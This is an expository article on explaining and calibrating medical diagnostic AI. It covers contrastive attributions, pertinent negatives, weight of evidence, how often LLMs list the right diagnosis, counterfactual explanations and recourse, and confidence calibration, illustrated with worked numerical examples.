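Heatmaps can also be contrastive, showing what favours one class over its rivals. In 2022, Wang and Wang proposed computing them from a class's probability instead of its score, since the probability rises only when the class gains on its rivals. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated their experiments on bird photographs where the model gave the second most likely species a probability above 10%. The ordinary heatmaps for the top two species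 looked much alike, while the contrastive ones were almost opposites.

They then kept only the areas that supported the runner-up and blurred the rest. Before blurring, the runner-up had on average 28.8% of the combined probability of the top two species. This rose to 46.1% when ordinary Grad-CAM chose the areas and to 75.9% when the contrastive version did. The contrastive version was therefore much more accurate at finding the areas that favoured one species over the other. Neither this study nor the one by Visser and colleagues used medical images, where two diseases may differ much more subtly than two bird species.

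### Two columns for a memory patient

Tekkesinoglu and Pudas designed a display that shows evidence for the predicted class as bars on the left and evidence for the runner-up as bars on the right. Their model uses 13 features, including memory scores, brain measurements and genetic risk. The method, a form of occlusion, makes one feature at a time unknown and measures the effect on both classes' probabilities. Accompanying text describes each value in words such as "high" or "very low".

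A reader can quickly see that the runner-up has evidence in its favour, which a chart for one diagnosis might not show. But this is close to the pair of explanations that Miller criticises. A poor memory score could support both impairment and Alzheimer's, and the reader would have to compare bars to see which it supported more strongly.

Eleven experts on Alzheimer's and related conditions reviewed five cases. In 71% of their responses, they judged both the prediction and the reasons correct. In another 14%, they accepted the prediction but not the reasons. One expert questioned a prediction of mild cognitive impairment (MCI), asking, "It is MCI because the gender is male?" Men made up 58% of the samples labelled MCI and 47% of those with normal cognition, so the model may have learned the proportion of men in each group of the study.

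The model had classified all five cases correctly, which probably made the explanations look better than they otherwise would have. It was right about 80% of the time on new data, but it misclassified 35 of 95 samples with mild cognitive impairment, the intermediate of its three labels. These are the cases in which a patient most needs to know the second most likely diagnosis. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas warn that the explanation of a wrong prediction might still look rational.

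### Findings whose absence matters

Doctors often tell two diseases apart by what a patient doesn't have. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The three symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. Doctors call such missing findings pertinent negatives.

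Dhurandhar and colleagues built a method that finds them for a neural network. It also finds pertinent positives, the smallest set of present features that would be enough for the same prediction on their own. To find a pertinent negative, the method searches for the smallest addition δ to the patient's data x that would make another diagnosis win:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,f(x,\delta) + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\lVert x+\delta-\text{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

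The term f gets smaller as a rival's score overtakes the original diagnosis's score. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few features. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network that has learned to reproduce realistic examples, so an implausible combination increases this term. The constants c, β and γ set the balance between these aims. For the flu patient, the search might add chills and sputum and stop when pneumonia overtakes flu. The explanation would then be "flu, because there are no chills and no sputum".

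A pertinent negative is a finding whose absence supports the prediction, unlike a negative attribution, which identifies something in the record that weakens the prediction. Occlusion with a healthy baseline can miss absent findings entirely, as it did with Joyce Acorn's lack of weight loss.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, company invoices and brain scans. In one image of a 3, the pertinent negative was a short line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. Absence is harder to establish in a medical record than in an image, because a record that doesn't mention chills may only mean that nobody asked. If the software treats every gap as a "no", it could tell a patient that a diagnosis rests on the absence of a symptom they actually have. The patient could correct this error without medical training.

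*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation. They differ mainly in how the result is presented. A pertinent negative would be given as "flu because you have no chills", and a counterfactual as "with chills, it would have been pneumonia".

### Weight of evidence

None of these methods separates what a finding contributes from how common each disease is. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, do this with weight of evidence, a measure that the statistician I. J. Good popularised. For a finding e and two diagnoses h and h′, it is the logarithm of how many times more probable the finding is under one than under the other:

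$$\text{woe}(h/h' : e) = \log\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid h')}$$

Suppose a certain finding occurs in 60% of patients with disease A, 10% of those with B and 60% of those with C. The finding is six times as probable under A as under B, so its weight in favour of A over B is log 6, or about 1.79. Its weight in favour of A over C is log 1, which is zero. A patient who asks "Why A rather than C?" should hear that this finding doesn't help to decide between them, even though most patients with A have it.

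To get from the evidence to a diagnosis, Bayes' rule adds the weight to the odds before the finding was known:

$$\log\frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(h' \mid e)} = \log\frac{P(h)}{P(h')} + \text{woe}(h/h' : e)$$

Now suppose that 90% of the patients in the training data had B, 7.5% had A and 2.5% had C.

| Disease | Share of patients | Have the finding | Share with both disease and finding | Probability given the finding |
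|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5% | 60% | 4.5% | 30% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 9% | 60% |
| C | 2.5% | 60% | 1.5% | 10% |

B is the most probable diagnosis, even though the finding counts against it. B was 12 times as probable as A before the finding and is still twice as probable after it. The finding supports A and C equally, so A comes second and C third because A is three times as common as C. An accurate answer to "Why B rather than A?" would be "Your finding points to A, but B is much more common." A ranked list can't show this, and an attribution chart usually doesn't, because the frequencies are part of its baseline.

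The weights for several findings can be added up if each is calculated given the findings before it. If a second finding always accompanies the first, whichever disease the patient has, it adds no evidence. Treating the two as independent would count log 6 twice and inflate the evidence for A over B from a factor of 6 to 36. When findings overlap, their order also affects their individual weights, because the evidence they share is counted under whichever comes first.

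Comparing one disease with a hundred others at once would overwhelm most readers, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues rule out groups in steps. In their example, the first step explains why the model predicted a viral disease rather than a bacterial one, and the next explains why it predicted flu rather than another viral disease. If each step removes about half of the remaining candidates, a hundred diseases take about seven steps. Each step displays the prior odds separately from the evidence.

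Most classifiers compute the probability of a disease given the findings, while weight of evidence needs the probability of the findings given the disease. For those classifiers, the researchers fit a second model that estimates how common each finding is among the cases the classifier assigns to each diagnosis. The second model uses the classifier's predictions rather than the true diagnoses, so the result describes the evidence as the classifier treats it. The estimates were accurate in a test where the second model's assumptions were correct, but the researchers caution that they didn't measure the error from wrong assumptions.

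They also tried the method with ten machine learning practitioners, who used it to examine a model that sorted news articles. Seven struggled with prior probabilities (how likely each category is before considering the evidence), and most ignored or misused them. Two answered wrongly because they confused a negative weight with a negative feature value. Most could still use the display to answer questions about the model's predictions. If professionals need a 40-minute tutorial, patients are unlikely to understand a chart of logarithms. The same information can be put in words, such as "six times as common in A as in B".

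### How often is the right diagnosis on the list?

Studies of ranked lists report top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first diagnosis is correct, and top-k accuracy, the share in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k. The difference between them is the share of cases in which a reader would find the correct diagnosis only by looking past the first one.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) tested CaBot, a system that searches the medical literature before answering, on doctors' referral letters for 72 patients who remained undiagnosed despite extensive tests.

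| System and cases | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 143 published cases | 52% | 78.3% |
| CaBot, 72 undiagnosed patients | 48.6% | 63.9% |
| CaBot, 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis | 23.1% | 30.8% |

For o1-preview, the correct diagnosis was among the alternatives in about a quarter of cases, which is a strong argument for showing them. The CaBot results need more careful interpretation because, for 46 of the 72 patients, the "right" diagnosis was only the specialists' leading suggestion. The much lower figures in the last row suggest that hints in some of the letters helped.

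Brodeur and colleagues also tested a later model, o1, on emergency patients and published the results in *Science* in April 2026. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the model identified the correct diagnosis or a close one at the first assessment in 67.1% of 76 cases. Two experienced physicians did so in 50.0% and 55.3%.

Language models find the correct disease more easily than they write a good list of alternatives. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, announced a study of 21 models in 2026. All reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they often failed to produce a suitable list of possibilities to test. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) scored the two tasks separately on blood disorders. Mistral 3 Large, for example, scored 54.2%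 for diagnosis and 36.9% for its alternatives. A list can contain the right answer and still omit a dangerous disease that a doctor should rule out. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this in 18 teaching cases. In the median case, o1-preview listed 92% of the diagnoses that doctors had marked as too serious to miss, which was not significantly more than physicians listed.

The scoring rules make these percentages hard to compare. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) counts exact matches separately from approximate ones, which may be a broader category of disease or an alternative that the case's writers had accepted. A model could therefore score an approximate match without naming the patient's disease. A list of ten diagnoses also has no guaranteed rate of including the correct diagnosis, unlike prediction sets, which aim to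 provide one.

### Are the reasons against each rival sound?

A language model can also give reasons for ranking each alternative lower, and researchers have mostly graded these reasons on their quality as medical arguments. Brodeur and colleagues had physicians score written reasoning on a ten-point scale for clinical documentation, which covers how well an answer summarises the case and justifies its list of diagnoses. The model got full marks for 78 of 80 answers, and experienced physicians for 28 of 80.

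In one of Buckley and colleagues' tasks, a model lists ten diagnoses with reasons for and against each, and another language model checks which reasons agree with the expert's discussion of the same case. If the model gives 20 reasons, the expert gave 16 and 8 match, then 40% of the model's reasons have the expert's support, and the model found 50% of the expert's reasons. This method penalises sound reasons that the expert left out, but it can detect one-sided answers that include only evidence in favour.

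Neither test measures faithfulness, because a model can get credit for a reason that had no effect on its ranking. Good prose isn't evidence of faithfulness either. Physicians failed to tell CaBot's discussions from those of human experts in 46 of 62 trials, partly because its developers had designed it to imitate expert discussions.

Buckley and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness by deleting normal findings from the cases, such as a scan that showed nothing wrong. Doctors often use such findings to rule out diseases. Top-1 accuracy fell by only 2–3% on average, so the models rarely depended on them to get the first diagnosis right. The researchers didn't check whether the models had cited those findings against a particular rival. To test a reason of that kind, a researcher would delete "no chills" from the flu patient's record, or change it to "chills", and see whether pneumonia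 moved up the list. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* measured similar shifts between a diagnosis and its strongest rival, but it tested evidence that the researchers had selected, not reasons that a model had given.

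## What would have changed the diagnosis?

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for the smallest change to the input that would give a different output. The explanation states that change, as in "If you had no difficulty swallowing, the model would not have predicted cancer." The search doesn't need a stated reason to start from, whereas changing "no chills" to "chills" in a flu patient's record tests a reason that a model has already given. The different output can be a named rival diagnosis, as in a contrastive question, but most methods are for models with only two outputs, such as disease and no disease.

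### The search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search as

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'), \qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Here x is the patient's record, x′ is a changed copy, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises a copy whose output misses y′, and d penalises one that differs too much from the original record. The software finds the copy with the lowest total penalty, raises λ to increase the penalty for missing y′, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

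The distance d divides each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how widely it varies in the data, so that years, blood values and other features are on one scale. It then adds up the absolute changes rather than their squares, which tends to leave most features unchanged and so keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a model predicts cancer from age and one symptom:

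$$\text{score} = -5 + 0.06 \times \text{age} + 2 \times (\text{difficulty swallowing})$$

The symptom counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability, and the model predicts cancer if that probability is at least 50%.

| Record | Score | Probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 65, difficulty swallowing | 0.9 | 71% | Cancer |
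| Age 65, no difficulty swallowing | −1.1 | 25% | No cancer |
| Age 50, difficulty swallowing | 0 | 50% | Cancer |
| Age 49, difficulty swallowing | −0.06 | 48.5% | No cancer |

The prediction for a 65-year-old who has difficulty swallowing therefore has two correct counterfactual explanations: it would be different if she didn't have that symptom, or if she were under 50. Occlusion also changes one feature, but it sets that feature to a fixed baseline value, whereas the counterfactual search chooses which features to change and by how much.

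Which change is "smallest" depends on the scale. If removing a symptom counts as a distance of 1 and the MAD for age is 10 years, changing the patient's age to 49 is a distance of 1.6, so the search returns the symptom. If the MAD is 20 years, the distance is 0.8 and the search returns age. At England's 3% threshold for cancer referrals, though, neither change would be enough. The patient would have to be 25 or younger and have no difficulty swallowing.

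Neither answer is advice for the patient. She can't become 49, and if a tumour is making it hard to swallow, relieving the symptom would leave the tumour in place. Leaving the symptom off the form would lower the model's estimate from 71% to 25% without changing her chance of having cancer.

The search can also return records that make no sense. When Wachter and colleagues applied an early version to law students' grades, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, so they had to force it to be 0 or 1. For a diabetes model with eight features, they kept values within the range of the training data. They found, for example, that one woman's risk score would be 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level were 154.3.

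Images are even harder to explain this way, because an invisible change to the pixels may be enough to make a neural network give a different label. The smallest change that alters the label on a photograph of a skin spot might therefore explain nothing to a patient. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual must describe a possible case, and that this is at least as important as being close to the original.

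### Several answers, realistic people and possible changes

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for several different answers at once. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{loss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K), \qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

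where c₁ to c_k are the counterfactuals. The first two terms do the same work as before, except that the loss stops rewarding changes once the output is safely past the threshold. The last term rewards variety. With two counterfactuals, the determinant of K is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are a distance of 1 apart and 0.94 if they are 3 apart. For the cancer patient, DiCE could return both the answer about swallowing and the one about age.

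Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about income, loans, credit and bail. Nearly all of its counterfactuals changed the model's prediction. They were more varied than those of other methods, but less similar to the original person. For example, the model predicted that a single 22-year-old woman who had finished high school would earn $50,000 or less. One counterfactual changed her into a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree.

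DiCE lets users set limits on each feature, which would exclude that answer. But limits on single features don't prevent implausible combinations, such as a higher degree at a younger age. *Show Me How* (2025) gives the medical example of an algorithm that treats features as independent and so might recommend less physical activity to a young overweight patient. The paper suggests adding rules that catch such results before the user sees them.

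*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) uses existing records to make the answers realistic. It links similar records in the training data into a network and treats links through regions with few records as longer. It then finds the shortest route from the person's record to one with the desired prediction, so the answer and every step towards it are real records. This is meant to avoid advice such as telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary without first gaining skills. The researchers tested it only on artificial data and handwritten digits, where it turned a 0 into an 8 through a series of intermediate images.

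Even a realistic record may describe a change that the person can't make. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) labels some features as immutable and allows others to change in only one direction, such as holding a doctorate, which a person can gain but not lose. *RealAC* (2025) lets users choose which features the search must leave unchanged.

For models that add up weighted features, the method of Ustun and colleagues can also prove that no permitted change would change the diagnosis. It would prove this for the cancer patient, because her age can only rise, which increases the score, and she can't choose to be without the symptom. Other methods may fail to find a change that works, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

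### Why loans are easier than diagnoses

Much of this research uses loans as its main example. In an invented case from Ustun and colleagues, a rejected applicant could get credit by reducing their number of credit cards from five to three, or their debt from $3,250 to $1,000. The model's output is the lender's decision, so an applicant who changes the output gets the loan. A diagnosis is a claim about the patient's body, so changing the model's output doesn't change whether the patient has the disease.

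*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes a change in the prediction, called "acceptance", from a change in the real condition, called "improvement". In its example, a hospital uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid. An ordinary counterfactual method may recommend cough drops, because the model predicts that visitors without a cough are healthy. The hospital would then let in a visitor who is still infected.

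Their own method recommends only actions on the causes of the outcome, and looks for the cheapest action a for which

$$P\bigl(Y=1 \text{ after the action} \mid do(a),\,x\bigr)$$

is high enough. Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as not being infected, and do(a) means that the person actually takes the action. For Covid, vaccination could qualify but cough drops could not. The method would have nothing to recommend to the cancer patient, because difficulty swallowing is an effect of the disease and she can't change her age. It also needs a correct account of what causes what, which developers of diagnostic models often lack.

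The same problem affects loans to some extent, since an applicant may meet the model's criteria without becoming more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) objects that existing methods usually ignore this, and proposes designing the model and its recommendations together. Predictions of future disease fall between loans and diagnoses. A person at risk of diabetes can lose weight, which may reduce the real risk, but a counterfactual explanation isn't evidence of how much.

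König and colleagues also distinguish acting on a decision from contesting it. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation that is true to the model, as counterfactuals are. Wachter and colleagues suggest using counterfactuals to check a record for errors. If the cancer patient learns that the prediction depends on difficulty swallowing, which she never had, she can have her record corrected.

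Features missing from the explanation may still have influenced the diagnosis. The answer about age doesn't mention her symptom, which adds 2 to her score.

### Which test could settle the matter?

A counterfactual search can show which test results would change the diagnosis. Patients can't choose their results, but they can have the relevant tests, which is a good reply to the objection that they can't act on these explanations.

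Suppose the cancer model also accepts two test results, each counted as 0 until it is known. An abnormal endoscopy (a camera examination of the gullet) adds 3 to the score and a clear one subtracts 3. A blood test adds or subtracts only 0.5.

| Test | Probability if normal | Probability if abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 11% | 98% |
| Blood test | 60% | 80% |

A clear endoscopy would change the prediction, while neither result of the blood test would. This explanation is easy to understand and gives the patient something to ask a doctor about. It is only as reliable as the model, which must have been trained on data from patients who had an endoscopy. The doctor also has to decide whether 11% is low enough to stop investigating.

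Doctors reason about rival diagnoses in a similar way, and the 2025 study by Liedeker and colleagues imitated this with a sentence template. For each alternative, the template named two findings that would have made it the most likely diagnosis. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Its system removes or edits a group of findings, measures how much the probability of the original diagnosis changes, and favours edits that leave the rest of the case intact. This preference matters because a diagnosis that changes only after an implausible or excessive edit may not give a clinically useful explanation, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out.

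Such answers are hard to check against reality. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* notes that an experimenter could in theory test whether making the suggested change alters the disease status, but nobody can produce a patient with altered anatomy. Treatment can sometimes substitute for this experiment. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* used DiCE to find which changes in blood markers would shift a prediction from cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) towards healthy donor. Researchers can compare these with the marker changes in patients whose antiviral treatment succeeds.

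### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

A chatbot user can ask the model directly, "What would have to be different for you to predict low risk?" *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven language models answer such questions. One task was to predict heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers ran each model on all 1,936 combinations of values in the dataset, so they knew exactly which changes would alter its prediction.

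When asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that changed the prediction, but the changes were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, yet on heart disease it overshot the smallest change that would have worked by an average of half the greatest possible distance. In about a third of cases it set all the features to extreme values. Such answers are true but uninformative, like telling a patient that the model would have predicted low risk for a healthy young person.

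When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter a model's prediction, the models usually changed too little. Only about 40% of the changes o3 suggested altered its prediction. For heart disease, the seven models found the smallest sufficient change, called the nearest counterfactual, in 10–19% of cases. Newer models have since replaced these, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on this task. A patient can check a chatbot's claim by entering the changed details in a new conversation, as the researchers did.

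### Single values and ranges

The nearest counterfactual lies just past the point where the prediction changes, so a slightly different value may not work. An insulin level of exactly 154.3 is also an odd thing to tell a patient. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, search for a range instead:

$$\min_{x'}\;d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x'+s)\ge\tau \;\text{ for every } s \text{ with } \lVert s\rVert\le\rho$$

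Here h is the model's score for the desired output, τ is the threshold and ρ sets the width of the range. The software first finds the nearest single answer, then looks for a value within ρ of it that fails. If it finds one, it adds that value to the list of cases that must work and searches again, until no value in the range fails. With a margin of five years, the cancer patient's answer about age would become "if you were between 39 and 49". Younger ages would work too, but the range is only as wide as the developer chose.

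Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether ranges help people. They recruited 236 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to estimate Dutch house prices with an AI's help. They randomly assigned participants to receive no explanation, SHAP scores, single-point counterfactuals or ranges. The counterfactuals described what would have made the AI's estimate 50,000 lower.

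For the first 20 houses, participants saw the details, the AI's estimate and any explanation before estimating the true price. Those given ranges made significantly smaller errors than those given no explanation (p < 0.05), but those given single points (p = 0.079) or SHAP scores (p = 0.163) did not. The paper's claim that ranges are superior to the other explanations is too strong, because the three types did not differ significantly from one another.

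For the next 20 houses, participants had to guess both the price and the AI's estimate from the details alone. No group did significantly better than another, so people had apparently not learned from the explanations how the model behaved. In the last 30 trials, they chose between the AI's estimate and their own. The group with ranges chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but only when all ten features of the house were visible. The AI tended to make smaller errors than the participants, so relying on it was usually sensible. Because Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, the experiment can't show whether ranges would also make people rely on a bad model.

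### Do standard quality measures match people's ratings?

User tests like this are rare. Röber and colleagues cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods include any evaluation with users. Developers mostly compare methods with calculated measures, such as how many features change or how close the new record is to real data.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these measures with the ratings of 167 people from an online panel. The participants rated 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. For each one, they judged whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five answers into one score.

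Across all 85 explanations, only one of the seven measures was significantly related to this score, with a correlation of 0.307. That measure, the trust score, compares how close the changed record is to real examples of its new class and to those of other classes. The other six had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1. Some measures were related to the ratings in opposite directions for mushrooms and obesity, so improving one of them might raise ratings in one application and lower them in another. Combining the measures didn't help much.

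For heart disease, no measure was significantly related to any rating. There were only 25 explanations, enough to detect strong relationships but not moderate ones. The search found no counterfactual for the other 35 of the 60 test patients, so a clinic using this method would have had no counterfactual to show most of them.

### "Because" or "if"?

*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) studied when people prefer a counterfactual to an ordinary causal explanation. Seventeen people, recruited through personal contacts, saw six scenes in which an automated home or office did something confusing. For each scene, they ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation.

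Participants had no clear favourite between causal and counterfactual explanations. They preferred causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation suggested how. On a five-point scale, they rated the wording of causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94) and the content of counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53).

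In one scene, a meeting room was locked because it was before 8:30 a.m. The counterfactual version, that the door would be open if it were not before 8:30, gave the same information more awkwardly. A patient's age, like the time of day, can't be changed, so "because you are 65" is probably better than "if you were under 50". A counterfactual such as "if your endoscopy were clear" may be more useful, because the patient can ask for the test.

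## How is a calibrated confidence figure obtained?

A clear endoscopy would lower the cancer model's estimate from 71% to 11%. These figures help a patient only if about 71 in 100 people given the first estimate have cancer, and about 11 in 100 given the second. The calculation does not ensure this. Its results look like probabilities even if the model is right far less often than they imply.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, partly because training rewards them for giving the correct label a high probability. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a large network can learn to classify nearly all its training examples correctly and then still improve its training score by becoming more confident about them. This confidence carries over to new cases, on which the network makes more mistakes.

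### Calibration and discrimination

A model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{diagnosis is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

For example, 80 of every 100 diagnoses with a confidence of 80% should be correct. Developers test this on cases with known diagnoses. They sort the cases by confidence into bins, often ten percentage points wide, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The table shows this comparison for an invented set of 100 skin spots.

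| Confidence | Spots | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 10 | 55% | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| 60–70% | 10 | 65% | 6 | 60% | 5 |
| 70–80% | 20 | 75% | 13 | 65% | 10 |
| 80–90% | 20 | 85% | 14 | 70% | 15 |
| 90–100% | 40 | 95% | 32 | 80% | 15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

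$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of cases, and |B| is the number in one bin. For the skin spots, the ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 points, usually written as 0.12. The ECE also includes gaps where the model's confidence is too low. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* notes that a medical model with too little confidence may be less useful and lose its users' trust.

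Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Assuming every spot in a bin has the bin's average confidence, the AUROC for the table is 0.63.

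A model can have a good calibration error and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose another model also diagnoses 70 of the 100 spots correctly but gives every diagnosis a confidence of 70%. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, and a patient with a doubtful diagnosis sees the same number as a patient with a clear one. Suppose a third model gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but its calibration error is about 0.29. A developer could correct this by changing 99% to 100% and 98% to 0%, but no adjustment to the constant 70% would help separate right diagnoses from wrong ones.

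### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is to divide all of a classifier's scores by one number, the temperature T, before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z is the score for a diagnosis. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together.

| Diagnosis | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 4 | 84% | 63% |
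| Mole | 2 | 11% | 23% |
| Keratosis | 1 | 4% | 14% |

The order stays the same, so temperature scaling can't reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

Developers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest total penalty on cases the model did not train on. The penalty for each case is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. Suppose ten such cases all have the scores in the table, and the true diagnosis is melanoma in six and a mole in four. A temperature of 2 is better than a temperature of 1 here because it lowers the total penalty from 9.7 to 8.6. Its milder probabilities are penalized less when the model is wrong.

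Guo and colleagues tested the method on photographs and text. It reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories. It generally did better on images than methods that fitted many more numbers, probably because the networks' calibration errors came mostly from general overconfidence.

Platt scaling, an older, related method, fits two numbers, a and b, instead of one. It multiplies a score by a, adds b and converts the result into a probability. Both methods assume that future patients will resemble those in the held-out set.

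### Would more data remove the doubt?

A confidence of 50% can have different causes. Two diseases may look identical in a photograph, in which case more training photographs would not help. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Or the model may have trained on too few similar spots. More training data could correct this second kind, called epistemic uncertainty.

An ensemble can help to tell them apart. The developer trains several networks for the same task, usually from different random starting points, and averages their probabilities. Where the training data settle the matter, the networks should agree, and where the data are thin, they may differ. The total doubt splits into two parts:

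$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

M is the number of networks, and p̄ is their average prediction. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 if one diagnosis has a probability of 100%, and 1 bit if two diagnoses have 50% each. The table applies the formula to two invented patients who have either melanoma or a mole.

| Patient | Melanoma probability from four networks | Average | Total doubt | Average doubt of each network | Disagreement |
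|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Ben | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

Both patients would see "50%". Anna's photograph is ambiguous, so she needs a different kind of information, such as a biopsy result. The networks give different estimates for Ben's, which suggests that the system was trained on too few spots like his and that its combined estimate deserves little weight.

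A Bayesian neural network reaches a similar result by treating each weight as a range of plausible values instead of a single number. The exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so developers approximate it. Guo and colleagues mention one approximation that uses a technique called dropout to switch off random parts of a single network on each run, then measures how much the predictions vary. This requires training only one network but running it many times for each patient.

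The networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer with high confidence if they have learned the same shortcut, such as relying on pen marks.

### Four sources of confidence in a language model

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 ways of estimating a language model's confidence in a diagnosis. These methods draw on four sources.

| Source | How it works | Is the text enough? | Main weakness |
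|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Software combines the probabilities of the tokens in the diagnosis | No | They measure doubt about wording as well as about the disease |
| Asking whether the answer is true | Software reads the probability of "True" in the model's reply | Only if the user asks many times and counts | The model favours its own answers |
| Agreement across samples | Software groups repeated answers by meaning | Yes | It misses errors that the model repeats |
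| Verbalised confidence | The model writes a percentage or phrase | Yes | The figures are usually too high |

Averaging **token probabilities** can make a model look confident in a long diagnosis that it was unlikely to write. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity, a name it writes as five tokens beginning with "Ant". "Ant" had a very low probability, but once the model had written it, the rest of the name was almost certain, so the average was 0.754. If the first token had a probability of 10% and the other four had 95% each, for example, the average would be 78%, but the product, which is the probability of writing the whole name, would be only 8%. The product is also flawed, because it tends to be lower for longer names and divides the probability of one disease among its synonyms. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from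 large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point in its subtitle, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Pre-test probability is how likely a disease is before a test.

Token probabilities are a better measure of confidence when the model only has to choose a letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. But calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which is worrying for diagnosis because the true disease may not be on the list.

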